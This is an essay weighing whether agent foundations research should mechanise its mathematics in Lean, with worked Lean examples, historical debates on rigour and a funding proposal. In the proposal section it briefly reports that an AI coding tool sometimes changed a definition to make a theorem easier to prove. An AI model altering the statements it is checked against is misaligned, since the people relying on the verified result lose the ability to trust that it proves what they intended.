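# Is it worth mechanising the mathematics of agent foundations?

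## What agent foundations is and what mechanising its mathematics means

Agent foundations is a branch of AI safety research that looks for mathematical definitions and theorems about agents, their goals and their reasoning. An agent, loosely, is anything that pursues a goal by choosing among actions. Researchers hope their results will serve as groundwork for aligning AI, which means building AI systems that do what people intend. They have mostly written their mathematics in ordinary prose and symbols, for human readers to check. A proof assistant is software that checks each step of a proof against fixed logical rules, and to mechanise mathematics is to write it in a language that a proof assistant can check. Mathematicians now do this on a large scale, mostly in a proof assistant called Lean. It is less obvious whether agent foundations should do the same, because its researchers do not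 yet agree on their basic definitions.

### What the field studies

In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair (2023) compares the theory the field hopes for with Newton's *Principia*, which let people answer questions about moving bodies. A comparable account of agents would let people work out how an agent may act and how to build a safe one. Altair asks, among other things, what optimisation is. Intuitively, an optimising process steers the world into a small set of states, but a ball rolling down a hill and water kept in a bottle by its cap also end up in a small set of states. A good definition should settle how these cases relate to evolution, people and AI systems. It might then help someone inspect a trained AI system and tell whether it contains an optimiser.

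Another question is what it means for an agent to choose when it is part of the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) starts by contrasting such an agent with a person playing a video game. The player is outside the game and can treat it as a function from button presses to pictures, so the best action is the input with the best output. An agent inside its world has no such function. Its action is itself part of the world, and only one action ever happens, so it is unclear what it means for that action to be better than the alternatives.

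The five-and-ten problem shows how badly this can go. An agent that cares only about money chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. Demski and Garrabrant write the agent as a short program that searches for a limited time for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. The world pays out whichever bill the agent takes. Given enough time to search, the program takes the five, even though it looks correct.

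The problem comes from Löb's theorem, by which a logical system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0". Suppose P has a proof. A long enough search finds it, and the agent takes the five, since 5 beats 0. The first half of P is then true because the agent took the five and got 5. The second half is true because the agent did not take the ten, and in logic an "if" sentence with a false condition counts as true. The agent's own logic can therefore prove that if P is provable, P is true, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P. An agent that works with probabilities fails differently, because it has to divide zero by zero to compute the expected payoff of an action it is certain not to take.

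An embedded agent is also smaller than its world, so its hypotheses cannot include an exact model of that world. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that replaces single probability distributions with sets of them, is one response. Other researchers study abstraction, including when two observers of the same data will arrive at the same concepts. Their work includes natural latents, which are variables that capture what several observed variables share. The field has loose boundaries. The 2023 dialogue *What's next for the field of agent foundations* uses the name for conceptual and formal work on agency, intelligent behaviour and alignment in general. This is a wider scope than the decision theory and logic of the early work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Demski and Garrabrant wrote *Embedded Agency*.

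### Why its researchers call it pre-paradigmatic

The term "pre-paradigmatic" comes from the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, for whom a paradigm is roughly the set of concepts, theories and methods that researchers in a field share. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a page on the wiki of Dovetail, a small agent foundations research group, explains that agent foundations has no such set. The field does have a cluster of problems that people agree need a paradigm, which is why Dovetail describes many of its projects as a search for definitions. *Deconfusion*, another page on the wiki, says that researchers have strong intuitions that certain formal objects should be definable and have certain provable properties, but have not yet managed to define them.

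Current work is consistent with this. Much of the field publishes on the forum LessWrong. For 2026, the forum's *Agent Foundations* index lists three papers by Vanessa Kosoy on predicting sequences, a post that uses a duality to derive utilities from probabilities, and another that treats agents as webs of beliefs.

Altair (2025) argues in *Agent foundations* that the field is neither quite mathematics nor quite science. It studies a real phenomenon with almost entirely mathematical methods, and its researchers are still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones. Altair's model is Alan Turing, whose definition of computation captured what people wanted to build, so that theorists could then make progress without checking it against reality again. A commenter on the post objected that computation may be a special case. Many concepts make intuitive sense but have never received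 a clean formal definition, and nobody knows yet whether agency is more like them or more like computation.

Not everyone in the field is comfortable with the talk of confusion, either. Wyeth (2026), in *We are confused about agency*, describes the title phrase as a membership signal for a research culture in which Wyeth is deeply engaged, and is unsure whether it is true. One can also read the field as already having a paradigm, the maximisation of expected utility, together with a list of places where it fails. This matters for mechanisation because, on that reading, much of the underlying mathematics (probability, utility theory, computability) is old and stable, and the part that may have to be discarded is smaller than "pre-paradigmatic" suggests.

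### An idea, a paper proof and a mechanised proof

Arguments about rigour in agent foundations tend to conflate three stages of work. The five-and-ten problem has passed through the first two. It began as the informal idea that an agent should compare what would happen if it took each action. The second stage was mathematics on paper, where the program and the argument from Löb's theorem showed that one natural version of the idea fails. To reach the third stage, someone would have to write the program, the logic it searches in and the notion of provability in the language of a proof assistant. They would also have to replace "enough time to search" with an explicit bound and prove that the agent's own logic can establish the crucial implication, which most readers will have accepted without proof.

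The word "formalise" adds to the confusion because it has two meanings. In agent foundations, it usually means turning an idea into ordinary mathematics. Lean users use it for the third stage, for which "mechanise" is less ambiguous. Two people can therefore agree that the field needs more formalisation but have quite different work in mind.

The stages also don't always come in order. Altair lists becoming less confused about a concept, defining it formally and proving theorems about it as separate activities, but adds that writing the definition is usually how one becomes less confused. Sometimes a generalisation drifts away from the example that prompted it, and Altair has to go back and analyse the example again. Anyone who mechanises a definition during this process will probably have to write it more than once.

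### How Lean checks a proof

Lean, which Leonardo de Moura released in 2013, is both a programming language and a proof assistant, and every expression in it has a type. The number 3 has the type Nat, for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A function from natural numbers to natural numbers has the type Nat → Nat. Statements are types too, which makes Lean suitable for proofs. As Lean's textbook *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* explains, a proof of a statement P is an expression of type P. A proof of "if P then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. A proof that something holds for every b is a function that takes any b and returns a proof for that b. Checking a proof therefore means checking that an expression has the claimed type, which is a routine task for a computer.

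Suppose that a researcher wants to define an optimal action in the traditional way, as an action whose payoff no other action exceeds, and to show that any two optimal actions have the same payoff. In Lean the definition and the statement might look like this:

```lean
def Optimal {A : Type} (u : A → Nat) (a : A) : Prop :=
  ∀ b : A, u b ≤ u a

theorem same_payoff {A : Type} (u : A → Nat) (a b : A)
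    (ha : Optimal u a) (hb : Optimal u b) : u a = u b := by
  sorry
```

A is any type of actions, and u is a function that assigns each action a payoff. "Optimal u a" means that every action b has a payoff no greater than a's, and Prop is Lean's name for the type of statements. The theorem takes two actions a and b, with proofs ha and hb that each is optimal, and concludes that their payoffs are equal. The word "sorry" is a placeholder for the proof.

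At this stage Lean has checked that the definition and the statement are well formed, but not that the statement is true. For example, it has checked that u applies to actions and that ≤ compares two numbers. A "sorry" can replace the proof of any statement, even a false one, and Lean attaches a warning to each declaration that contains one. If the researcher had claimed instead that every payoff function has an optimal action, Lean would have accepted it with the same warning. That claim is false, because if the actions are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the payoff of each action is the number itself, no action is optimal. The mistake would become apparent only when somebody tried to replace the "sorry" with a proof and could not.

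For the original statement the proof is one line:

```lean
theorem same_payoff {A : Type} (u : A → Nat) (a b : A)
    (ha : Optimal u a) (hb : Optimal u b) : u a = u b :=
  Nat.le_antisymm (hb a) (ha b)
```

Since hb is a proof about every action, it is a function, and applying it to the action a, written "hb a", gives a proof that a's payoff is at most b's. Likewise, "ha b" is a proof that b's payoff is at most a's. The lemma Nat.le_antisymm, from Lean's own library, takes two such proofs and returns a proof that the payoffs are equal.

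Lean's kernel performs the final check on this term. *Type Checking in Lean 4* defines the kernel as a program with only the machinery needed to construct and check expressions in Lean's logic. In *Lean*, lecture notes from MIT, Freer and Subramanian (2026) put the standard kernel at about 8,000 lines of code. They compare a proof term to a certificate in cryptography, which may be hard to find but which a small, trusted checker can verify. The check is the same whether the term came from a person, a tactic (a program that builds proof terms) or an AI system after many failed attempts. Programmers have also written independent kernels, so checking a term with more than one may reveal a bug in one of them.

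A proof that the kernel accepts is only as reliable as the lemmas and axioms it depends on. According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in The Lean Language Reference, the editor marks a theorem as checked even if a lemma it depends on still contains a "sorry". The command "#print axioms" reveals these gaps because it lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and Lean records each "sorry" as an axiom.

None of these steps tests whether Optimal is the right definition, a question that is still open in agent foundations. By writing u : A → Nat, the researcher assumes that payoff is a function of action, and Demski and Garrabrant say an agent inside its world cannot assume this. The theorem is correct whether or not they are right. The kernel also cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended, a property called faithfulness, though a tool named Comparator can at least confirm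 that a submitted proof proves exactly the statement in a trusted file.

### Definitions, statements and proofs as separate targets

The example also shows that there are three things to mechanise, and that a researcher can stop after any of them. Mechanising a definition requires deciding the type of everything in it. That discipline is useful where, as Demski and Garrabrant complain, nobody can yet say what optimisation by an embedded agent is "without making major type errors". But every concept the definition depends on must already exist in Lean, and in an unsettled field the definition is also the part most likely to be replaced.

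Once the definitions exist, writing a formal statement takes little extra work. The author has to write down every hypothesis, and other people, or an AI system, then have an exact target to attempt. The assurance that the statement is true comes from the proof, which has traditionally taken most of the labour.

Changing a definition can also create more work than changing a proof. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, and, according to the textbook, later work normally needs to know only that a proof exists. Anyone can therefore replace a clumsy proof with a better one without affecting the theorems that depend on it. But a change to a definition can break every theorem that mentions it, and somebody then has to repair them.

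People who cannot yet define the object they want have another option. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* suggests postulating a property as an axiom and exploring its consequences before investing in constructing a model. This is close to the situation *Deconfusion* describes, in which researchers are surer of the properties than of the object. The approach is risky because Lean can prove anything from contradictory axioms, including 1 = 0.

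### Mathlib, blueprints and autoformalisation

Most people who use Lean build on Mathlib, its shared library of mechanised mathematics. Freer and Subramanian counted 266,437 theorems and 127,144 definitions from 772 contributors in it in March 2026. Mathlib covers algebra, analysis, topology, the measure theory that underlies probability and much else, and a researcher can apply any theorem in it without understanding the proof. But it is incomplete, and ambitious projects regularly have to build missing theory before they can even state the result they want to prove. Freer and Subramanian describe a project that mechanised de Finetti's theorem, which concerns random sequences whose probabilities stay the same when the terms are reordered. The project is relevant to agent foundations because probability is a standard tool there. It took more than 43,000 lines of Lean, and most of the effort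 went into measure theory that Mathlib lacked. Projects like this contribute what they build to Mathlib, which reduces the work for later ones.

Large projects usually begin with a blueprint, a written plan that breaks a proof into lemmas and records which depend on which. In *Coordinating large formalization projects*, Massot (2025) traces the idea to Flyspeck, which mechanised Thomas Hales's proof about packing spheres in three dimensions. Hales had to reorganise the paper proof substantially, and he published the plan as a book. 700 of the lemmas carried cash bounties. Massot later wrote the software that most Lean projects use for their blueprints.

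In the usual procedure, as *LeanArchitect* (Zhu, Monticone and colleagues, 2026) describes it, mathematicians write out the argument in detail, Lean experts translate each definition and statement with "sorry" in place of the proofs, and contributors then fill the gaps in any order. Its toy example is the theorem that a + b = b + a, which depends on two lemmas, one proved and one still open. The plan, or blueprint, so marks the theorem's statement as finished and its proof as unfinished. This division of labour can work very well. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* reports that volunteers had been working on the blueprint for the prime number theorem at weekends until participants in a 2025 workshop finished the remaining goals in five full working days.

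That theorem, however, had been known for more than a century, and a blueprint needs an existing proof to break into steps. Much of agent foundations has no proofs yet, or at most conjectures about definitions that may be abandoned within a year. A blueprint is more useful for the parts of the field that already have complete written proofs.

AI systems can now translate ordinary mathematics into a proof assistant's language, including definitions and statements as well as proofs. This is called autoformalisation. Freer and Subramanian report that in February 2026 a project to mechanise Maryna Viazovska's theorem on packing spheres in eight dimensions merged more than 50,000 lines of AI-generated Lean with no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The labour of writing that much Lean by hand used to be the main reason not to mechanise mathematics.

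People must still judge whether a paper is interesting, which the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, in the Simons Foundation article, separates from whether it is correct. Journals assess both, and Lean addresses only correctness. In agent foundations, judging whether a paper is interesting includes judging whether its definitions describe agents at all, and a researcher may need years and several discarded theories to decide that. The question is therefore which parts of the field are worth the effort of mechanising, and at what stage of their development.

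## The case for exploring informally first

Several people in or close to agent foundations think proof assistants have little to offer the field yet. They think researchers should explore with examples, conversation and sketches on paper until they have some trust in a definition, and write Lean afterwards, if at all. They don't object to mathematics itself. Altair, for example, spends the working day reading mathematics books and trying to formulate and prove theorems. Four arguments of varying strength support exploring informally first.

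### Finding the definitions is the slow step

The bottleneck in agent foundations is finding the right definitions. A proof assistant only checks what follows from a definition after someone has chosen it. If both premises are true, mechanisation speeds up a step that isn't the bottleneck.

Altair defends the first premise in *Agent foundations*. Altair thinks researchers already have the information they need about agents but don't yet understand it, much as axioms and definitions already settle whether a conjecture is true. In a LessWrong dialogue on how paradigms form, Altair and a writer named Elizabeth discuss what success would look like. Early in the twentieth century, mathematicians had an intuitive notion of an "effective method", a calculation that a person could carry out, and they proposed several formal definitions of it. Turing then modelled a person following an algorithm.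 Readers found the model compelling, and within a few years others had proved that each rival definition was either equivalent to Turing's or covered only part of it. Altair expects a paradigm for agency to arrive in the same way, through a framework that readers recognise as right. When Elizabeth asked whether the field was reducing anyone's confusion yet, Altair said it was not.

Quinn Dougherty defends the second premise in *Speedrunning 4 mistakes you make when your alignment strategy is based on formal proof* and in the comments under it. One reader suggested writing every proposed solution to alignment, along with its implicit assumptions, in a proof assistant. Dougherty replied that "Implicitly is where most preparadigmatic work happens". Formalisation starts once somebody has accepted an assumption as a premise, and formal methods do not test that premise afterwards. The hard part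 is noticing the assumption. *Asking the Right Question* (2026), which recommends formal methods for overseeing AI systems, concedes that if mathematics can express most of what we care about, many problems of oversight come down to whether one is asking the right question.

History offers some support too. In *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"* (1994), a collection of letters about rigour in mathematics, Morris Hirsch recalls Élie Cartan's 1925 book on Riemannian spaces, the curved spaces that general relativity uses. Cartan wrote that a Riemannian space was very difficult to define, and he never defined one. Mathematicians can now make the book rigorous quite easily, but they use a theory that others invented after it was published. If Cartan had needed to formalise his work in a proof assistant like Lean, he would have had to stop at the first definition.

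People also differ in when they want their definitions. Saunders Mac Lane describes a 1982 conversation with Michael Atiyah about how they did research. Mac Lane started by getting the definitions he needed and then worked out what might be true of them, while Atiyah thought hard about a vague situation and reached the definitions and theorems at the end. Mac Lane attributed the difference to their fields, algebra and geometry. Agent foundations, as Altair describes it, is closer to Atiyah's approach.

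The trouble with this argument is that it treats finding definitions and proving theorems as separate activities. The philosopher Imre Lakatos spent much of his career denying that they are. In *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (1963), an imaginary class discusses Euler's formula, which says that a polyhedron with V corners, E edges and F faces satisfies V − E + F = 2. A cube has 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher offers a proof:

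1. Remove one face and stretch the rest flat on the table. F has dropped by one, so the task is now to show that V − E + F = 1 for the flat network.
2. Cut every remaining face into triangles by drawing diagonals. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total does not change.
3. Remove the triangles one at a time from the outside. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face, and again the total does not change.
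4. The last triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

Then a student produces a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle. It has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, and 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Lakatos thinks it is better to find the step in the proof that fails for the hollow cube than to declare that it isn't a polyhedron, which he calls monster-barring, or to restrict the theorem to some safe class of solids. Nobody can stretch the hollow cube flat after removing a face, so the class limits the theorem to polyhedra that can be flattened this way. The proof has led the class to both a more exact theorem and a new concept. According to Gregory Currie (1979), the central thesis of Lakatos's philosophy of mathematics is that proofs help people discover things, apart from establishing results.

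If Lakatos is right, a researcher who puts off proofs until the definitions are settled may wait for ever. His example supports early attempts at proof, on paper or otherwise, more than it supports early mechanisation. Anyone trying to prove in Lean that every polyhedron flattens would have found the gap in step 1. But Lean would also have required a definition of "polyhedron" before anyone could state the formula, and the class later disputed what counts as a polyhedron.

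### Work on a definition is lost when somebody replaces it

Researchers in an unsettled field will replace many of their definitions, and the Lean code that depends on the old ones will stop working. An hour of mechanisation is therefore worth less, on average, before a definition settles than after.

The topologist William Thurston made a version of this argument in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), concluding that "for the present" formal proofs were "mostly irrelevant". He compared writing formally correct mathematics to writing a very large computer program, where most of the work goes into keeping definitions consistent and choosing the right level of generality. Because the "right" definitions change as a program grows, programmers usually have to rewrite it often, sometimes from scratch. He thought mathematicians who formalised their work would have to rewrite every old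 paper they relied on and spend much of their time on international standards commissions.

Even a correct and important proof can be made obsolete by a more general one. Thurston conjectured that every three-dimensional manifold (a space that looks like ordinary space close up) breaks into pieces with a standard geometry, and he proved this for a large class called Haken manifolds. He predicted that a general proof would make proofs of special cases obsolete and would probably not extend his own. Grigori Perelman proved the general case in 2002 and 2003 by a different method. If someone had spent years mechanising Thurston's proof in the meantime, the mechanised proof would have lost much of its logical value, though any parts that other topologists could reuse might have kept theirs.

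One answer is that changing a definition also breaks proofs on paper, where the break can go unnoticed. A researcher who changes a definition in a blog post can go on citing last year's theorem about the old one, whereas Lean reports every proof that no longer works. Programmers also start writing code before a design is final, because they find problems with the design by running the code.

Thurston was also too pessimistic about standards. Mathlib's contributors have agreed on more than a hundred thousand definitions. Thurston did call the mechanisation of mathematics "very worthwhile", and he expected interactive proof software to become part of a mathematician's normal equipment. But Mathlib covers mostly mature mathematics. In a July 2026 talk summarised in the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), Terence Tao attributed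 much of AI's success in mathematics to centuries of work on "canonical definitions". Agent foundations has few of those, so the same tools should help it less.

Stating theorems more generally can reduce the work lost when definitions change. Albert Schwarz defends physicists who leave some freedom in their definitions by saying that they are really working with several rigorous definitions at once. Similarly, in Lean one can prove a theorem about any object with certain listed properties, and the theorem still holds after any change of definition that keeps those properties. How much work this saves depends on how often and in what way the field's definitions have changed, which is covered in the later discussion of shared libraries.

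### People get attached to what they have encoded

The main source for this argument within the field is Adam Shimi's *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* (2021). Shimi, who came to alignment from theoretical computer science, describes how a researcher can be drawn into formalising too soon. An informal argument that seemed clear falls apart when a colleague asks what a term means. The researcher turns to mathematics for relief, rushes out an ad hoc definition and starts to study its properties. The definition becomes the object of research, and nobody goes back to check whether it fits the idea it was supposed to capture.

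Shimi admits doing this with goal-directedness, roughly the property of acting in pursuit of a goal. John Wentworth, who works on abstraction, pointed out the mistake, and Shimi also retracted an earlier claim that one could clarify goal-directedness without considering the concept's purpose. Shimi therefore advises against falling in love with any formalisation.

The case against early mechanisation also assumes that people are slower to abandon something the more work they have put into it, and that a definition in Lean represents more work than one on paper, especially once other people's theorems depend on it. If both are true, encoding a definition will make the field slower to drop it. Thurston describes a related effect across generations. A group of mathematicians can keep a set of ideas alive for years even though its papers record only the formal part. Newcomers read the papers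 more literally, and the machinery that is easiest to write down gradually displaces other ways of thinking. Thurston lists several ways to think of a derivative, including the slope of a tangent, an instantaneous speed and the best linear approximation near a point. The differences between them tend to disappear when somebody turns them into precise definitions. In agent foundations, the ways of thinking lost like this may include the right one.

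A shared library would also put some pressure on definitions to be general, because they have to serve many users. Shimi warns against importing mathematicians' taste for generality and elegance into work that aims to capture a concept accurately. If only Euclidean spaces will ever come up, looking for the exact axioms that would let a definition work in any topological space is a distraction.

Shimi's evidence is introspection about definitions on paper. Nobody in this debate has measured whether people keep mechanised definitions longer than they should, and if the attachment comes from the comfort of returning to formal work, most of it forms before anyone opens Lean. AI systems also weaken the premise about effort, because a researcher is less likely to be attached to two thousand lines that a machine wrote overnight. A better reason to worry is that other people's theorems depend on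 the definitions, and this dependence grows as the library succeeds.

Encoding could even make a bad definition easier to drop. In the comments on Shimi's post, Wentworth recommends testing a concept against at least three uses that are as different from one another as possible. A researcher could write such tests in Lean and run them against each new definition. A definition of optimisation, for instance, might have to count a simple model of evolution as an optimiser and exclude a ball rolling down a hill. People would still have to decide the right answers, but they could no longer forget a case without noticing. Shimi also gives philosophers and social scientists the opposite advice, encouraging them to build more mathematical models because their habits already protect them from too much formalism.

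### Understanding matters more than certification

Researchers work on agent foundations to become less confused about agents. Certifying that a theorem is true doesn't reduce that confusion, so the time would be better spent on explanation.

Thurston made the classic version of this argument. He argues that mathematicians produce human understanding, and that theorems are one means to it. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a huge computation to prove that four colours suffice for any map, their proof was controversial. Thurston attributes the controversy mostly to people's desire to understand why the theorem was true, and little to doubts about whether the proof was correct.

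Thurston supports the point with two episodes from his own career. Early on, he proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, and published them in a conventional, forbidding style. Within a couple of years, other mathematicians were advising students to stay out of the subject, though plenty of open questions remained. When he moved to three-dimensional manifolds, he was slow to publish proofs and concentrated on conveying his ways of thinking, in lecture notes that he mailed to about 1,200 people, and that field flourished. The first episode is a worrying precedent for a field as small as agent foundations.

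Thurston was defending his own work, however, and *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote his essay often forget this. In *Theoretical mathematics* (1993), the paper that provoked both his essay and the collection of letters, Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had used his theorem on Haken manifolds as a cautionary tale. They described it as a grand insight that lacked a full published proof and became a roadblock for many investigators. Armand Borel, who rejected much of what they said, suspected that the lack of solid proofs had harmed Thurston's programme too.

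Dougherty applies the argument from understanding to proof assistants. Imagine that an alien sends a one-gigabyte proof of the Riemann hypothesis written for Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, and Coq accepts it. Dougherty says that this does not oblige anyone to believe the theorem, since a proof you don't understand is evidence like any other. A commenter asked what could go wrong, given that hardware faults are so rare. Dougherty thought a bug in Coq or a mistake in the formal statement more likely, but said the argument didn't depend on such errors, because the state of the art in mathematics lies in people's understanding of proofs. A friend had suggested dividing a million lines among a thousand experts. Dougherty guessed that this might double or triple the assurance, but that nobody would understand the whole proof. Dougherty therefore doubts that proof assistants will help agent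 foundations researchers make progress or teach, because those researchers care more about understanding proofs than about having them certified.

The best reply comes from Tao, whose writing on intuition Dougherty cites. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Terence Tao* (2026), Tao says that one can study any piece of a Lean proof in isolation. Ordinary papers sometimes don't make clear which steps matter. In a Lean proof every step is explicit, so a reader can set aside the lemmas that look standard and focus on the strange one. This has already happened with problems posed by Paul Erdős. An AI system produced about 3,000 lines of Lean for one of them, other people had AI systems summarise the proof, and some then wrote their own proofs. Tao expects that whole professions may develop around simplifying such proofs.

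He is less optimistic about what happens if nobody does this work. At the July talk, the Simons Foundation reports, he described 100,000-line proofs that even the people who prompted the AI systems may not understand, and he said that other mathematicians are unlikely to accept or use a result until someone explains it. This also bears on a common defence of rigour, made by Jaffe and Quinn, that finding a proof often yields new insights. Schwarz gives the example of Gauss, who calculated that the length of a certain curve agreed with a certain average to many decimal places. Calculating more digits could have brought him as close to certainty as he liked, but he looked for a proof instead, and in the process discovered properties of elliptic functions that were far more interesting than the original conjecture. Gauss made these discoveries by doing the work himself, so if an AI system finds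 the proof, researchers get the insight only if they read it.

Certification is still useful because it lets people build on a proof they do not understand. Thurston grants that mathematicians sometimes want a result only to quote it. They were quick to rely on his theorem because they trusted him and the experts he had talked to. Such trust works where there are enough experts, but agent foundations has few, and hardly anyone has read some of the proofs it relies on, including one about natural latents. The human processes Thurston describes for checking mathematics are weakest in this kind of field, so the argument from understanding shows that mechanisation is insufficient, but not that the field can do without it.

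### Do mathematical sketches call for more rigour or less?

Some people who know the field well also worry that researchers who find a mathematical model can easily start looking for ways it fits agents and stop asking whether it makes sense from first principles. Agent foundations may be full of models that researchers keep because of this confirmation bias. Others reply that physicists and economists routinely sketch ideas in mathematics, much as people do in words, and that a sketch need not follow the rules of an established theory. That is true, but a sketch in equations looks more finished than one in words, so readers may trust it too much.

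Jaffe and Quinn would call for more rigour. They hold that proof does for mathematics what experiment does for the natural sciences, and that speculation without it eventually goes wrong. The Italian school of algebraic geometry, in their telling, collapsed after a generation of brilliant guesswork. In 1973 two respected Russian mathematicians announced a result in quantum field theory. Jaffe and two colleagues waited two years for the proof before returning to the problem, and the Russians later retracted the claim. Jaffe and Quinn accepted speculation but wanted authors to label it, by writing "conjecture" instead of "theorem" and "supporting argument" instead of "proof", and to leave much of the credit to whoever supplied the proof.

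Many of their colleagues found this too strict. Atiyah wrote that mathematicians must be free to act in a "more buccaneering style" when a subject is new, and pointed out that William Hodge's reputation had not suffered from his faulty proof of his most famous theorem. The historical examples are also open to dispute. The historian Jeremy Gray says the Italians' lack of rigour is a modern perception. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn complained that Thurston had steered the discussion away from "truth in advertising", a point on which few of the correspondents had opposed them. Agent foundations could adopt the labels now without formalising anything in Lean.

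The comparison with experiment should trouble an advocate of informal exploration. Altair finds it hard even to think of a relevant experiment. A field that has no experiments and puts off its proofs must rely mainly on its members' sense that an idea has clicked to correct its mistakes, and Altair observes that people can feel less confused "even when their beliefs make no sense". A critic in the comments on *Agent foundations* goes further, saying that attempts at difficult science without tight feedback from observation almost always fail. Another commenter answered with a list of concepts that came from thought rather than experiment, including Einstein's account of simultaneity, information theory and Turing machines. The critic replied that mathematics is seductive because it seems to confer certainty before anyone knows whether the model is useful, and that the theories on the list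 succeeded because scientists went on to test them. The claim about testing seems right for physics but less clear for Turing machines, which people accepted largely because of the equivalence proofs.

Tao's account of how mathematicians mature suggests where rigour helps. *Terry Tao on rigor in mathematics* (2013), a post on a philosophy blog, sets out his three stages. Students begin with informal intuition in the pre-rigorous stage, learn to work precisely in the rigorous stage, and return to intuition in the post-rigorous stage with the technique to support it. Advocates of informal work like to cite the last stage, which nobody reaches without passing through the middle one. In an early version of the same advice, *On requests for career advice*, Tao says that the point of rigour is to destroy bad intuition while "clarifying and elevating good intuition". Individual researchers can be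 post-rigorous about probability or logic, but it is hard to see how anyone could yet be post-rigorous about agency, because there is no agreed rigorous theory of it to master.

Confirmation bias can enter at two places, and they need different remedies. A researcher who expects a theorem to be true may skim over the step where its proof fails. More rigour helps there, and a proof assistant helps most, because it checks every step regardless of what the author expects. A researcher may also be too ready to believe that a definition describes agents. Proof checking doesn't protect against that, and it may do harm if people take a checked theorem as support for the definition it uses. In Quanta Magazine's *What Makes for 'Good' Mathematics?*, the interviewer raised the old warning that a subject too far from its empirical source is in danger of degenerating, and Tao agreed that mathematics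 has to be grounded. A definition of agency would have to be grounded in awkward examples, intended uses and perhaps experiments on existing AI systems, which the critic of Altair's post says are cheap to run. Wentworth found fault with Shimi's definition of goal-directedness by comparing it with the idea it was meant to capture, and formalising the definition in Lean would probably not have exposed the problem.

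## The case for mechanising early

People who want to mechanise early think AI systems have weakened the case for exploring informally, which rests on the idea that mechanisation takes a researcher away from thinking about definitions. If an AI system writes the proofs, the researcher writes only the definitions and the statements, which a search for definitions requires somebody to write down exactly anyway. A researcher could therefore put a definition into Lean while still doubting it, have an AI system work out what follows, and discard the definition if the consequences are wrong.

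A definition of optimisation, for example, should exclude a ball rolling down a hill. To test a definition, a researcher writes a simple model of the ball in Lean, states that it satisfies the definition, and leaves "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. If an AI system finds a proof overnight, the definition has failed the test. In Lakatos's classroom, progress depended on a student who happened to think of the hollow cube. A prover that searches for such examples could make the same cycle of proof and refutation much faster. Thurston's worry about rewriting everything when definitions change is also less serious if a machine can rewrite most of the code.

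### Preparing questions for AI provers

In December 2024, before AI systems could mechanise mathematics reliably, the LessWrong post *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance* urged researchers to agree on formal definitions and prepare lists of questions. It did not ask them to re-prove known theorems. The idea was that AI systems might soon supply a great deal of mathematical labour, which a field could use only if it had precise questions ready.

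The post expected the window to open in two to three months, by about March 2025. It opened roughly a year later. In the summer of 2025, several AI systems reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, about half of them with formal methods, according to Kontorovich's *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025). But in September Kontorovich, a number theorist, still could not state most theorems of interest in Lean, because its libraries were too small. The project on packing spheres in eight dimensions merged its AI-generated Lean code only in February 2026. In May, UW PLSE's *Autoformalizing Double Rounding* (2026) described how a programming languages student who had taken one class on proof assistants, and had not enjoyed using them, turned to Claude Opus 4.7 to mechanise a paper.

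The error in the forecast did no great harm, because a list of questions can be set aside for a year until a prover is available. But in a field that is still replacing its definitions, some of the questions on a list written for March 2025 would probably have been out of date by the time an AI system could attempt them. Questions about the older mathematics that the field relies on would have been less likely to go out of date.

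### A proposal to mechanise existing work

A 2026 proposal on Manifund, a site where people pledge money to projects, shows what early mechanisation might involve. Its author is a mathematician with some experience of Lean who has completed MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. The proposal is to mechanise existing mathematics from AI safety. Candidates include work by Wentworth, Kosoy and LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, and older results from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including those on quantilizers and logical induction. Quantilizers are agents that choose at random from the best few per cent of actions instead of always taking the best one. Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved.

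The author would write every definition and statement without AI help and leave most of the proofs to AI systems. Each theorem or conjecture would have a short article in ordinary mathematical language, without proofs or intuitions, and a Lean file that follows the article closely, with "sorry" in place of every nontrivial proof. AI systems would write the proofs in a second file, and Comparator would check that those proofs prove the statements in the first. A reader would then need to study only the article and the first file.

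The first file would also contain sanity lemmas, which are easy facts that ought to hold if a definition means what its author intended. For the earlier definition of an optimal action, which uses ≤ to compare payoffs, one sanity lemma would be that every action is optimal when all payoffs are equal. If the author typed < instead of ≤ by mistake, no action would ever be optimal, since no payoff is less than itself. Lean would still accept a proof that any two optimal actions have the same payoff, because there would be no optimal actions to serve as a counterexample. But the sanity lemma would be false, and trying to prove it would expose the mistake.

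The Manifund author insists on writing the statements by hand because nobody has a robust tool for checking them, and has seen Claude Code occasionally change a definition to make a theorem easier to prove. In *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026), a Lean library for research papers in economics and computation, a language model writes the Lean code, and people check, with a language model's help, that the formal statements match the paper. Garg's method requires less writing from people, but writing the statements by hand gives an AI system fewer chances to alter them. Writing them by hand makes most sense, as the Manifund author says, when statements are short compared with their proofs.

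The author asked for between $7,000 and $30,000. The smaller sum would cover two months at $3,500 a month, including $3,000 for salary and $200 for AI systems. The larger would cover six months at $5,000 a month, including $4,000 for salary and $500 for AI systems and servers. Nobody had bid on the project by 28 July 2026.

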